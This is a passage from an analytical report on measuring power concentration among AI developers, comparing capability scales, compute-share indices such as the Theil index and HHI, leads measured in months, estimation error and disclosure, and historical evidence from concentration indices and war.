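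Epoch AI maintains that the scale is linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis disputes this because the size of each step depends on the assumption that the same S-shaped curve fits every benchmark, and on which benchmarks researchers happened to build. He suspects that part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 came from new tests of mathematics and coding that suited the new models, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

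*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much the spacing can matter. It used a similar scale, built from 4,605 benchmark scores, to estimate how fast the price of AI was falling at constant quality. Removing six benchmarks that models might have seen in training barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of the three statistical treatments, it reduced the estimated annual fall in price by 0.40 to 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, which was most of the fall. A Theil index of capability would depend on spacing in the same way, so agreement about the ranking would not make it reliable.

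High scores also overstate what models can do in a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

### Deployed capability

A more promising approach is to measure how much capable AI each developer runs. This "deployed capability" is the amount of AI work multiplied by a weight for its quality. Amounts of work have a zero and can be added together, so developers' shares of them are meaningful, and only the weight still has the scale problem.

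One workable version takes the compute a developer uses for inference, q, and its best model's ECI score, c, and defines its holding as

q × 2^(c/d)

where d is the number of ECI points that make a unit of compute count double. This form has a useful property. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every holding by the same factor, which cancels out of the shares, so the missing zero no longer matters. The choice of d still does.

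The next table applies the formula to the three largest users of compute at the end of 2025. It assumes that all three spent the same fraction of their compute on inference, because there are no matching estimates for each developer. The scores, from a mid-2026 table by Epoch AI, are 153.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 153.43 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 149.62 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Points that double the weight, d | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | T | HHI |
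|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality weight | 39% | 35% | 26% | 0.012 | 3,413 |
| 10 | 42% | 37% | 21% | 0.036 | 3,559 |
| 5 | 44% | 39% | 17% | 0.069 | 3,746 |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 8% | 0.183 | 4,321 |

T rises fifteenfold from the first row to the last, while the HHI rises by about a quarter. The weight can also change which developer leads. If the same chips had run the models of early November 2026, when Anthropic's scored 174 and OpenAI's scored 169, Anthropic would have led for any d below about nine.

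The right value of d depends on the work. For sorting email, extra quality adds little once a model is good enough, so d should be very large. For finding a security flaw that weaker models always miss, no number of weaker models can replace one strong one, so d should be close to zero. Because power might come from either kind of work, whoever publishes the index should report results for at least two values of d and treat a rise as a warning only if it appears in all of them.

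Using market prices avoids the need to choose d. If work is measured in tokens and weighted by the price per token, the result is revenue, so revenue is one measure of deployed capability, with customers setting the weights. Lewis similarly concludes that money is the least bad measure of capability, because it at least reflects what an improvement is worth to someone. But prices can distort the measure, since a developer with loyal customers can charge more for the same quality, and AI that Google builds into free products has no price.

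Prices also cannot measure growth in deployed capability over time. Zhu finds that new models enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. List prices per token for existing models therefore barely changed between January 2025 and July 2026, while the price of a given level of quality fell by about 40% a year. This limitation matters less for shares, which compare developers within a single quarter.

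The amount of work is also difficult to measure. Bogaart and colleagues report that newer chips can outperform older ones at inference by much more than their raw speed suggests, so H100-equivalents may undercount developers with the newest hardware. With open models, also called open-weight models, another problem is whether to credit the maker or the company that runs them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Fireworks, a company that runs such models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. Crediting those tokens to the models' makers would imply power they mostly lack, since a maker cannot withdraw a model that others have downloaded. For a measure of power, it makes more sense to credit the company that runs the model.

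### Leads measured in months

An analyst can measure how long ago the leader reached a rival's current level instead of dividing capability into shares. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 about 93 days earlier, so the open-weight frontier was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

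Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data and cites an average of about four months on the ECI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Epoch AI cautions that open-weight developers may tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the true gap wider.

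The first developer's lead over the second is shorter and less stable. On 11 November, Anthropic was five ECI points ahead of OpenAI. The record score had risen from 150 to 174 in the previous fifteen months, or 1.6 points a month, so five points represented about three months of progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it above every Anthropic model except Fable 5.2, which was eight days old. By Raschka's method, OpenAI was then about a week behind.

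Some tests rank a different company first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. The leader also varies by subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, and Epoch AI later published a figure three points higher. Revisions can therefore be more than half as large as the November lead.

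GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

A lead in months has a strong mathematical advantage over a share index of capability because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring the scores, taking their logarithms or moving their zero point would change T but not the date on which the leader passed a given level. Researchers also know the order better than any other part of the data. Epoch AI's range for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 was 158 to 169. Yet by November, Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, though Mantell and Stewart had scored the two models only three points apart. Adding an obscure laboratory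 to the panel changes T but not the lead. A lead is also easy to explain to a legislature, because it is roughly the time others would need to catch up.

But how much capability a one-month lead represents depends on the pace of progress. Mozilla calculates that a lag of 4.4 months corresponds to horizons 1.74 times as long, assuming they double every 5.5 months. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, the same lag would correspond to horizons 2.3 times as long. A constant lead could therefore become more dangerous as progress accelerates. A lead also doesn't measure how many copies of its model the leader can run, and it can miss control by a few developers. If two developers were level with each other and two years ahead of everyone else, the measured lead between them would be zero. T would also miss their dominance if the panel contained only those two. Reporting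 the lead over the third developer and over the best open-weight model would show how far ahead they are.

Trends in the lead can also be misleading. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line on one index and forecast that the open-weight gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

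For capability, a lead in months is a better signal than a share index, which depends on a scale that nobody can justify. Shares are better for compute and revenue. A developer with both a lengthening lead and a growing share of compute would be more concerning than one with either alone.

### Models that only their makers use

Public scores cover models that outsiders can test. Developers usually have newer ones, because a finished model goes through safety testing and preparation for customers before release, and employees can use it during that time. A company may also hold a model back because it is expensive to run, it could be misused or rivals would learn from it. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results to calculate an ECI score, and a developer does not have to supply any for a model it keeps private.

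The delay before public release can be short. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it publicly on 13 October. Other systems stay restricted. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table lists a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research as unreleased, with no score. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to paying customers but reserved Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards, for vetted groups. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026), published a few days earlier, reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. That model was not in any public ranking at the time.

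The true lead is the public lead plus the leader's delay between first using a model and releasing it, minus the follower's delay. If both companies wait two months, the public lead equals the true lead. If the leader is one month ahead in public but waits six months while the follower waits one, the true lead is six months.

The error is likely to grow when one developer pulls far ahead, which is the situation an early warning is meant to detect. Competition pushes developers to release good models quickly, and the leader would then feel less of that pressure. It might gain more by using its best model for its own research than by selling access to it. Its public lead could then stay at a few weeks while its real lead grew. A regulator could correct for this by requiring developers to report confidentially when they start using each new model internally and how it scores on a common set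 of tests.

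## What uncertain and unseen shares do to the result

Every index of compute so far in this report was calculated as if Epoch AI's medians were exact and the five labs were the whole industry. But the medians could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips, and most of the world's AI compute belongs to users nobody has listed or counted. Errors in the known shares make the Theil index less precise. Missing holders are a bigger problem because they can shift the index to almost any value.

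### How well the five shares are known

Epoch AI gives each lab a range that it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure for the end of 2025. The last two columns are calculated with one lab at the bottom or top of its range and the other four at their medians. T is 0.058 when all five labs are at their medians.

| Lab | 90% range (million H100e) | Main basis for the estimate | T, lab at bottom | T, lab at top |
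|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of power capacity | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's part of them | 0.054 | 0.110 |
| Anthropic | 0.84–1.72 | A memo by OpenAI | 0.071 | 0.063 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's part of them | 0.089 | 0.053 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about two data centers | 0.066 | 0.048 |

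OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts gigawatts into chips by dividing by the power each server draws, assuming that OpenAI's fleet grew with the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling at the time. The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI's figure covers. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e.

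Anthropic had published nothing comparable for 2025, so Epoch AI's estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI widened the range because a company describing a rival to its investors has reasons to distort the number. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. If Anthropic's compute had also been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have been about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of the range, and T would have been 0.080. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the gap that don't require the memo to be wrong, such as cheaper chips and growth that came late in the year.

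Some physical evidence supports the higher figure. Amazon built its Indiana campus for Anthropic, and it probably built a second one for Anthropic in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e. Together they would give Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting anything it rents elsewhere.

Google's and Meta's total computing fleets are fairly well known, but not how much of them each company's AI lab uses. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half (range 20% to 61%) and 57% of the other half (40% to 81%). For Meta, it assumes that the lab had about half of the company's working chips (33% to 81%). The evidence includes offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls this estimate "vibe-sy".

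SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all its chips were at two sites, and SpaceX, now a listed company, has described both. The main uncertainty is whether part of an extension to the second site was already running on 31 December. Epoch AI gives this a one-in-three chance.

### How much of T is error

T can change much more when the estimates for several labs are wrong at once. Its highest value within the five ranges is 0.195, when OpenAI and DeepMind are at the top of their ranges and the other three labs are at the bottom of theirs. OpenAI and DeepMind then hold 70% of the compute between them. The lowest value is 0.016, when OpenAI is at the bottom of its range, SpaceXAI is at the top of its range and the other three have about 1 million H100e each, which makes the five labs nearly equal.

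Both values are very unlikely. Each lab's true figure has about a 5% chance of falling beyond a given end of its range. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five fall beyond the ends that produce 0.195 is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The low extreme needs fewer coincidences, but OpenAI, DeepMind and SpaceXAI would still all have to be at or near the ends of their ranges.

The typical error is a more useful figure. Suppose each lab's error is independent and lognormal, with a spread that matches Epoch AI's range. A lab is then as likely to have twice its estimate as half of it. A second-order approximation, which allows for the curvature of T, gives an average T of about 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

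The average T is higher than the 0.058 calculated from the medians because the medians are close together, and most errors would move them further apart. The clearest example in the table is Anthropic, which is near the middle of the five. T is higher at both ends of its range than at its median. A T calculated from best estimates for developers of similar size will therefore tend to be too low, and the gap grows as the estimates get worse.

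The small rise in T during 2025, from 0.048 to 0.058, disappears when this uncertainty is included. Epoch AI's ranges for the end of 2024 are wider, and DeepMind's runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100e. Epoch AI calls its assumption about DeepMind's part of Google's fleet in that year "a fairly unprincipled guess". The same approximation gives an average T of about 0.08 for 2024 too, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

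If two readings were each as precise as the one for the end of 2025, with independent errors, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.043. T would need to move by about 0.08 before a reader could be 95% confident that its true value had changed. For OpenAI's growth to raise T by that much, with the other developers losing share in proportion to their size, OpenAI's share would have to rise from 28% to 40%.

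The errors in successive readings are correlated, which helps a little. If Epoch AI has misjudged DeepMind's part of Google's fleet in one quarter, it has probably misjudged it in the same direction in the next, so much of the error cancels when the two readings are compared. If the correlation is 0.8, a rise of about 0.04, which corresponds to OpenAI reaching 35%, would be enough to indicate a real change. This works only while the method stays the same, so whoever publishes the index would have to recalculate all the old readings whenever the method improved.

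Errors that affect every lab equally cancel out of the shares, but some errors affect only certain labs. A longer delay between buying chips and switching them on would lower the estimates for Google and Meta but barely change OpenAI's, which is based on power already in use. Other errors raise one lab's estimate while lowering another's. If Anthropic rents more of Google's chips than Epoch AI assumes, DeepMind has fewer than estimated.

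### The compute that nobody has assigned

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for AI. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five labs' 6.1 million H100 equivalents are 38% of the operating total in the first case and 51% in the second.

Epoch AI does not try to break down the remainder. Likely users include less prominent language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and people working on image generation, biology and robotics. Some of it belongs to the labs' own parent companies. Based on Epoch AI's median estimates, the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users had about 830,000 H100e and Google's internal services outside DeepMind had about 740,000, each more than SpaceXAI had.

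Dividing the missing 62% of the 16 million total evenly among some number of unseen holders shows how it could change each index.

| Unseen holders | Each one holds (H100e) | T | Normalised T | exp(H) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 million | 0.53 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 4,133 |
| 8 | 1.2 million | 0.02 | 0.01 | 12.7 | 801 |
| 16 | 617,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 19.5 | 563 |
| 100 | 99,000 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 60 | 363 |
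| 1,000 | 9,900 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 250 | 329 |

T is about the same whether one organisation holds all the unseen compute or a hundred small users share it. It falls almost to zero if eight holders have 1.2 million each, because each would be about the size of one of the labs. A reader given a T of 0.55 could not tell whether a single unknown organisation had most of the world's AI compute or nobody outside the five labs had as much as 1%.

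The algebra shows why T has no ceiling. Measured as fractions of the world total, the five labs' shares contribute 0.962 to the entropy. If m unseen holders divide the remaining 0.617 equally, each has 0.617/m, and together they contribute 0.617 × ln(m/0.617). Adding the two parts gives

H = 1.260 + 0.617 ln m

The panel now has m + 5 members, so

T = ln(m + 5) − 1.260 − 0.617 ln m

When m is large, ln(m + 5) is almost the same as ln m, and T is close to 0.383 ln m − 1.260, where 0.383 is the five labs' combined share. Each tenfold increase in the number of unseen holders therefore adds almost 0.9 to T, even though the labs' shares stay the same. Even complete information about the five largest developers cannot give an upper bound on T without some information about how many others there are.

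Knowing the number of holders would still leave a wide range of possible values for T. With exactly a hundred unseen holders, T would be 0.55 if their shares were equal and 2.29 if their shares were as unequal as possible without any being larger than OpenAI's.

The effective number, exp(H), avoids most of the faults that T showed when developers entered or merged, but it still depends on how many holders share the unseen compute. The same formula gives an effective number of 3.5 × m^0.617, where m is the number of unseen holders, so it roughly quadruples when m rises tenfold. Its minimum is 3.5, when a single holder has all the unseen compute, and it has no upper limit.

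The HHI behaves differently because squaring makes small shares negligible. The five labs contribute 325 points. The m unseen holders add 10,000 × 0.617² ÷ m, which is 38 points for a hundred holders and 4 for a thousand. The total is therefore practically the same for a thousand holders as for a million.

### A floor for the HHI and none for T

Akimitsu relies on this property when his sources name only the largest companies in a market. He squares the named shares and leaves out the square of the remainder, but he counts the remainder in the market total so that the named shares are not inflated. Squares cannot be negative, so the result is a lower bound. His convention gives 325 for compute.

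The HHI also has an upper bound if no unseen holder has a share above some limit c, because the squares of the unseen shares then add up to at most c times their total. With OpenAI's 10.9% of world compute as the limit, the unseen holders add at most 672 points, which puts the HHI between 325 and about 1,000. That range is wide, but all of it is far below the 1,800 threshold. The assumption could fail, because Epoch AI does not know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to developing their own frontier models and thinks it might be a great deal.

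Nothing similar works for T. Leaving the unseen holders out of the entropy gives a lower bound for H, since each of them would add to it. But T is ln n minus H, so this gives an upper bound for T only if n is known. The only guaranteed lower bound for T is zero, which is uninformative. Adding the remainder to the panel as a single member called "others" doesn't solve the problem either, because it produces the table's first row, in which an imaginary company dominates the industry.

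The HHI depends on the size of the remainder, though hardly on how many holders share it. If only 12 million H100e were working, each lab's share would be a third larger and the HHI's floor would rise from 325 to 579. T for a panel with a hundred unseen holders would rise from 0.55 to 0.92.

Using shares of the world total would also show growth in the five labs' combined share, which an index of the five alone can't measure. Epoch AI estimates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. If the two had equal shares throughout, their contribution to the HHI would rise from 200 points to 3,200.

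It is debatable whether most of the missing compute belongs in an index of AI developers. A company that uses its chips to recommend videos is not a developer in the relevant sense, although it could become one by reassigning them. Excluding such users would reduce the missing compute, but nobody has measured by how much.

Akimitsu also labels every figure as measured, derived from measurements, modelled on stated assumptions, or a proxy for something else. All five compute estimates would count as modelled, and a published index should carry that label too.

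### Samples of customers

Usage and spending shares often come from surveys, which add a different error. Suppose twelve developers have exactly equal shares, so that the true T is zero, and 100 surveyed companies each name the developer they mainly use. By chance, some developers will get eleven or twelve answers and others five or six. The sample shares are less equal than the true shares, so their entropy is too low and their T too high.

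A standard approximation for the average shortfall in entropy is (n − 1) ÷ 2N, where N is the number of independent answers. Here that is 11 ÷ 200, or 0.055. Sampling alone would produce a T almost as large as the one for the five labs' compute. With 500 companies, the average shortfall would be 0.011.

N is the number of independent choices, so a very large volume of data can still be a small sample. A routing service may handle trillions of tokens, but if a few hundred heavy users generate most of them, N is closer to a few hundred. Analysts can subtract the estimated bias, but the correction requires n, the number of developers, which a sample may not reveal. A survey of 100 companies has a 37% chance of missing a developer that 1% of companies use.

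The HHI is also biased upward in small samples. For the twelve equal developers and 100 answers, it would average 925 instead of 833. But we can correct this bias exactly, without knowing how many developers the survey missed, by multiplying the sum of squared sample shares by N, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by N − 1.

Epoch AI estimated each lab's compute separately, so its figures are not a sample of this kind. As in such a sample, though, random errors in the estimates push T upward on average because they make equal shares look unequal.

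### Hiding and splitting

The errors discussed so far are unintentional, but developers would have a reason to influence the index if a high reading led to investigations or new rules.

If OpenAI understated its compute by a fifth, T would fall from 0.058 to 0.045, more than undoing the apparent rise during 2025. If SpaceXAI did the same, T would rise to 0.075, because the smallest member would look even smaller. Leaders therefore benefit from hiding compute and small developers from exaggerating theirs, and both practices make the industry look more equal.

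A developer could also divide its compute between companies that appear to be separate. If OpenAI became two equal firms on paper, T would fall to 0.043 and the HHI would fall from 2,219 to about 1,815, just above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. No formula can detect this, so both measures need a rule that counts everything under common control as one holder, as competition authorities do with corporate groups. The rule matters more for T than for the HHI, because a split can also be used to raise T. If SpaceX divided its lab's compute among ten subsidiaries, T would rise to 0.86, while the HHI would fall by only about 90 points.

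Investments do not always show who controls a developer. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners hold mainly non-voting shares, and a company owned by Anthropic's co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Under a test of voting control, Anthropic would count as a separate developer, however much it relied on its partners' chips.

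Developers could also influence the index by timing their leases. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements under which Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. Compute on that scale could pass from one developer in the panel to another between two quarterly readings, and then back again. If the index used shares on the last day of the quarter, developers would have an incentive to arrange their leases around that date. Averaging shares over the quarter would make this more expensive.

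Hiding an entire fleet would be harder. A million H100e needs about a gigawatt of electricity, and Epoch AI already uses satellite images to estimate when new parts of a data center start working, although the images do not show who is renting the chips inside.

It would matter a great deal if a developer succeeded in hiding a large amount of compute. If a sixth developer had secretly assembled as much as the other five combined, T for all six would be 0.32 and the HHI about 3,050, but the published T, which covers only the other five, would still be 0.058.

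### What disclosure would settle

Stock markets have recently become the main source of new information. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's listing in November. All of the five labs except OpenAI now belong to listed companies.

Anthropic's filings might replace OpenAI's memo as the basis for Anthropic's share. 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that the amended prospectus puts Anthropic's capacity at more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, doubling in 2027. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives 5 gigawatts for 2026. The two figures may count different things, such as chips in use and sites under contract. Until someone reconciles them, Anthropic's compute remains uncertain by more than 40%.

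Most figures in the prospectus are in dollars, which are hard to convert into chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. An analyst looking at the first figure would think the company had hardly any compute, and the second figure covers compute it did not yet have. Short-term compute also costs more than compute under a long lease, so the same money buys fewer chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that short-term compute made up $5 billion, or about half, of Anthropic's infrastructure spending in the third quarter.

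Suppliers' accounts can sometimes fill gaps in the data on developers' shares. In early 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that two unnamed customers supplied 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in quarterly revenue and that no other customer supplied more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta, another CoreWeave customer, was spending at most $800 million a year there, which limits how much compute it could have been renting. Nvidia gave no percentage in its annual report, writing only that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue through cloud providers.

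None of this reduces the largest source of error, which is uncertainty about DeepMind's and Meta's compute. In the approximation used above, knowing both exactly would cut the standard deviation of T to about 0.017, while knowing Anthropic's exactly would leave it at about 0.03, because Anthropic is close to the middle of the panel. DeepMind and Meta's lab are parts of much larger companies that need not report how they divide their chips. Alphabet comes closest to reporting this, with a $16.8 billion expense line in 2025 that consists mostly of shared AI research but also includes philanthropy and legal costs. Alphabet does not say how much of that sum paid for computing.

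AI laws were written for purposes other than measuring concentration. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used to train each model and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials could use it to calculate an index of training compute, which outsiders cannot do at present. But the documentation does not cover a developer's whole fleet of chips, and the public would not see it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to disclose how many chips they have.

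An outside auditor with access to internal records could determine how Google and Meta allocate their compute and confirm all five labs' figures using the same definition. The auditor could publish only the HHI or the effective number, without any company's share. That might make developers more willing to cooperate, but readers would have to trust a figure they could not check.

Auditing the five would still leave the other 62% of the world's compute unattributed. A reporting threshold could address this at modest cost. If governments required every organisation that used more than 100,000 H100e to report it, anyone below the threshold would have at most 0.6% of the world total. By the same reasoning as before, all the unreported holders together could then add at most about 40 points to the HHI. That would fix the HHI almost exactly, but T would remain unknown until someone had also counted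 every small user.

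## How concentration indices have performed as predictors elsewhere

Even with better data, an index of developers' shares can warn of harm only if it changes before the harm occurs. The record for AI developers is far too short to test whether it does. Researchers have tested similar indices on wars between great powers and on prices in concentrated industries, where the records cover decades, and the results are mostly discouraging.

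### Great powers and war

Singer, who designed CON with Ray, had already used it in a 1972 study with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey. They calculated how unevenly the major powers shared military, industrial and demographic capability, and tested whether this predicted how much war followed. Wayman later used an updated version of their data in *Bipolarity and War*. The number of major powers varied between four and eight. The data had a reading every five years from 1815 to 1965, with three dates moved by a year or two to avoid the world wars. The outcome was the number of nation-months of war in the five years after each reading, so three powers fighting for ten months would count as thirty.

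According to *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996), Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that an even distribution of capability was more peaceful than a concentrated one in the nineteenth century, but less peaceful in the twentieth. A warning indicator based on the first 85 years of their data would therefore have been wrong for the next 65.

The series had only about thirty readings, or fifteen per century. With fifteen independent readings, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Single events can also dominate so short a series. The readings for 1913 and 1938 each came just before a world war, and those two wars probably account for much of the twentieth-century result.

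Besides CON, Wayman used the combined capability share of the two strongest powers, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.90. The top two held more than half of the major powers' capability about 66% of the time, and 73% of the major powers' wars broke out in those years. An alarm that was on whenever the top two held more than half would have caught only slightly more wars than one switched on at random for the same amount of time. It would also have missed both world wars, which began when the powers were closer to equal. Three-quarters of the wars that began in such periods were large, compared with a quarter of those that began when two powers dominated.

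Wayman's explanation is that a dominant power can restrain its allies because it doesn't need them. Germany in 1914, by contrast, felt surrounded and had one European ally, so it gave Austria-Hungary unlimited backing against Serbia. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest, because the pattern weakens with other cut-offs and none of Wayman's correlations accounts for more than half of the variation in war.

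He also measured how far the powers had grouped themselves into alliances. This measure had a correlation of only 0.12 with CON, so one could infer almost nothing about the blocs from the shares. An index of AI developers' shares would likewise leave out the leases and shareholdings that connect the developers.

Another dispute in this literature resembles the problem of tiny developers on the panel. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted alliance clusters among all states and then the possible pairings between clusters. In 1960 a cluster consisting of Finland and Mongolia raised the number of pairings from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. His measure puts the 1950s among the decades with the most separate blocs, while Wayman's, which covers only major powers, gives them the fewest since the Napoleonic Wars. The two measures also led to opposite conclusions about whether more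 blocs meant more war in the twentieth century.

### A relation with a peak in the middle

*The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield, 1992) found that wars were most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration and less frequent at both extremes. An alarm for the risk of war based on concentration would therefore need more than one threshold.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of war within five years is 1.6c(1 − c), where c is a concentration index running from 0 to 1. The risk rises from 26% when the index is 0.2 to a peak of 40% at 0.5, then falls to 26% at 0.8 and 14% at 0.9. An alarm set to sound whenever the index is above 0.5 would not start until the risk had peaked, and would continue as the risk fell. An alarm that sounded between about 0.3 and 0.7 would be better, but setting those limits requires knowing where the peak is.

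A peak could also explain why the results differed between centuries, though it doesn't fit the dates well. A straight line slopes upward when fitted to readings below the peak and downward when fitted to readings above it. But Wayman finds that concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War, so some of the twentieth century's most important readings are at the low end. The two studies also measured different things. Mansfield counted how often wars began, while Singer and his colleagues measured how much fighting followed. By Wayman's figures, periods of low concentration had slightly fewer wars but much larger ones.

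The peace on the right-hand side of the curve should not reassure anyone worried about AI. Powell quotes the political scientist A. F. K. Organski's argument that a much stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants". War is then rare because the weaker side has no hope of resisting. That outcome is itself the harm for someone worried about one actor imposing its decisions on everyone else. Mansfield's curve might still apply to some dangers from AI, such as reckless races between near-equals, but a monopoly cannot count as safe in a warning about power concentration.

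Mansfield also divided concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them. Both affected war, and the effect of each depended on the level of the other. A single index can't record both components. For example, the HHI is 2,500 both for four equal developers and for five developers of which one has 40% and the others 15% each. If Mansfield's result held for AI, these two industries could carry quite different risks. T distinguishes them (0 and 0.105), but it is also 0 for two equal developers. Publishing T next to n would preserve both components, and this is one of the few findings that favor T over the HHI. However, the threshold for T would then have to change with n, and a panel whose membership changes every year would never keep the same n long enough to establish that threshold.

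### Four decades of CON

Ray returned to the index almost forty years later, after a book had called CON the most potent single predictor of conflict between states. In *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, Ray and Bentley (2010) re-examined that claim and found that the studies gave inconsistent results and that the theories linking CON to conflict tended to be implausible or illogical. They did not blame the formula. So even if T's behavior when developers enter or merge were corrected, T might still not have a reliable connection to the outcome.

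Other ways of measuring the balance of power have done no better. Powell lists one study that found an even distribution of power more peaceful, others that found preponderance more peaceful, and others that found no significant relation. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether equality or dominance is more likely to trigger military disputes.

Powell offers a possible reason. In his model, two states bargain over territory, and either can attack instead of accepting an offer. Neither knows how costly the other would find a war. When one state grows stronger, the other becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but the stronger state also demands more. The balance of power alone does not determine which effect is larger. Let p be the first state's chance of winning a war, q the share of the territory it already holds, and g the gap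 between them. Under Powell's simplest assumptions, the probability of war is

g − g²

until the gap reaches one-half, and 25% for any larger gap. The table applies this to a state with a 70% chance of winning.

| Territory the state already holds | Gap, g | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 16% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 24% |

The distribution of power is the same in every row, with T at 0.082 if the chances of winning stand for shares of power. War becomes likely when a state has much less than it could expect to win by force, and measuring power alone does not reveal this. Powell points out that most studies had not controlled for what states already held, which may be one cause of their contradictory results. His model includes only two states, whose relative strength never changes, and he does not know of a good way to measure q in practice. The equivalent for AI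 would be to compare a developer's capability with the terms it currently gets from governments, suppliers and customers. A developer that had become much stronger than it was when its contracts and legal obligations were set might be more dangerous than one that had been equally strong for years.

The correlation between equality and conflict may also result from a common cause. Gibler argues in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* that states enter the international system in regional clusters and that neighbors develop in similar ways, so differences in strength between them hardly change over time. On this account, near-equal pairs fight more because of where and when the two states were formed. AI developers' shares could be misleading in a similar way. A general boom in AI might increase both the leading developer's share and the industry's political influence, without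 either causing the other.

### Entropy's defeat in antitrust

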